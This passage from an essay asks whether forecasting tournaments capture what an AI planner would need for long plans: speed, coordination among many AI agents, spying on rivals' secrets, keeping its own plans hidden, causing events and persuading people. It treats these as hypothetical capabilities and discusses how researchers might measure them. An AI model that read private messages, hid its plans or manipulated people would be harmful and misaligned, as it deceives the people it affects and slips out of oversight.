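One of these is speed, since AI systems can make in minutes a forecast that takes people days. A planner that can react within minutes needs to predict only what will happen in those minutes, and it can notice a failed step early enough to try again. Deciding quickly helps little when the decision takes a long time to carry out, such as when tanks need a week to arrive. The tournaments don't measure how much anyone would gain by acting sooner.

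Coordination may matter more than speed in a long plan. Each of the ten steps in the earlier example could depend on a different official doing their part. Kosoy argued that people are slow to share information and don't fully trust each other, and that AI systems might do better at both. Copies of one system might also share a goal, though they would tend to make the same mistakes. Tournaments provide a little evidence about combining forecasts, but none about whether a thousand AI agents could carry out a plan together.

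Learning a rival's secrets can help a planner more than reasoning better about public facts. In Gartzke's example of two countries dividing $100, a spy who told country A exactly how much a war would cost country B would raise A's average gain from $54.50 to almost $75. A couldn't gain as much by reasoning about public information, but it might if an AI system could read B's private messages. A planner would also benefit from keeping its own plans secret, because its rivals would forecast less accurately. Questions based on public news don't test how well an AI system can discover secrets or keep them.

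A planner with enough power can cause some events instead of having to predict them. Just before the 2026 Iran war, traders on Polymarket doubted that an attack was imminent, but an official who knew the order had been given could be almost certain of it. That official still had to predict how long Iran would keep the Strait of Hormuz closed.

An AI system could also try to influence events by persuading people. Barak and Edelman doubted that extra intelligence would help much, since even a clever adult struggles to talk a child out of a toy or a dog out of a bone. One participant in the discussion answered that a person is much better than another dog at getting the bone, because a person can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more. Forecasting scores don't measure how persuasive an AI system could be. To measure that, researchers would have to compare what people do after an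 AI system tries to persuade them with what they do after a person tries.
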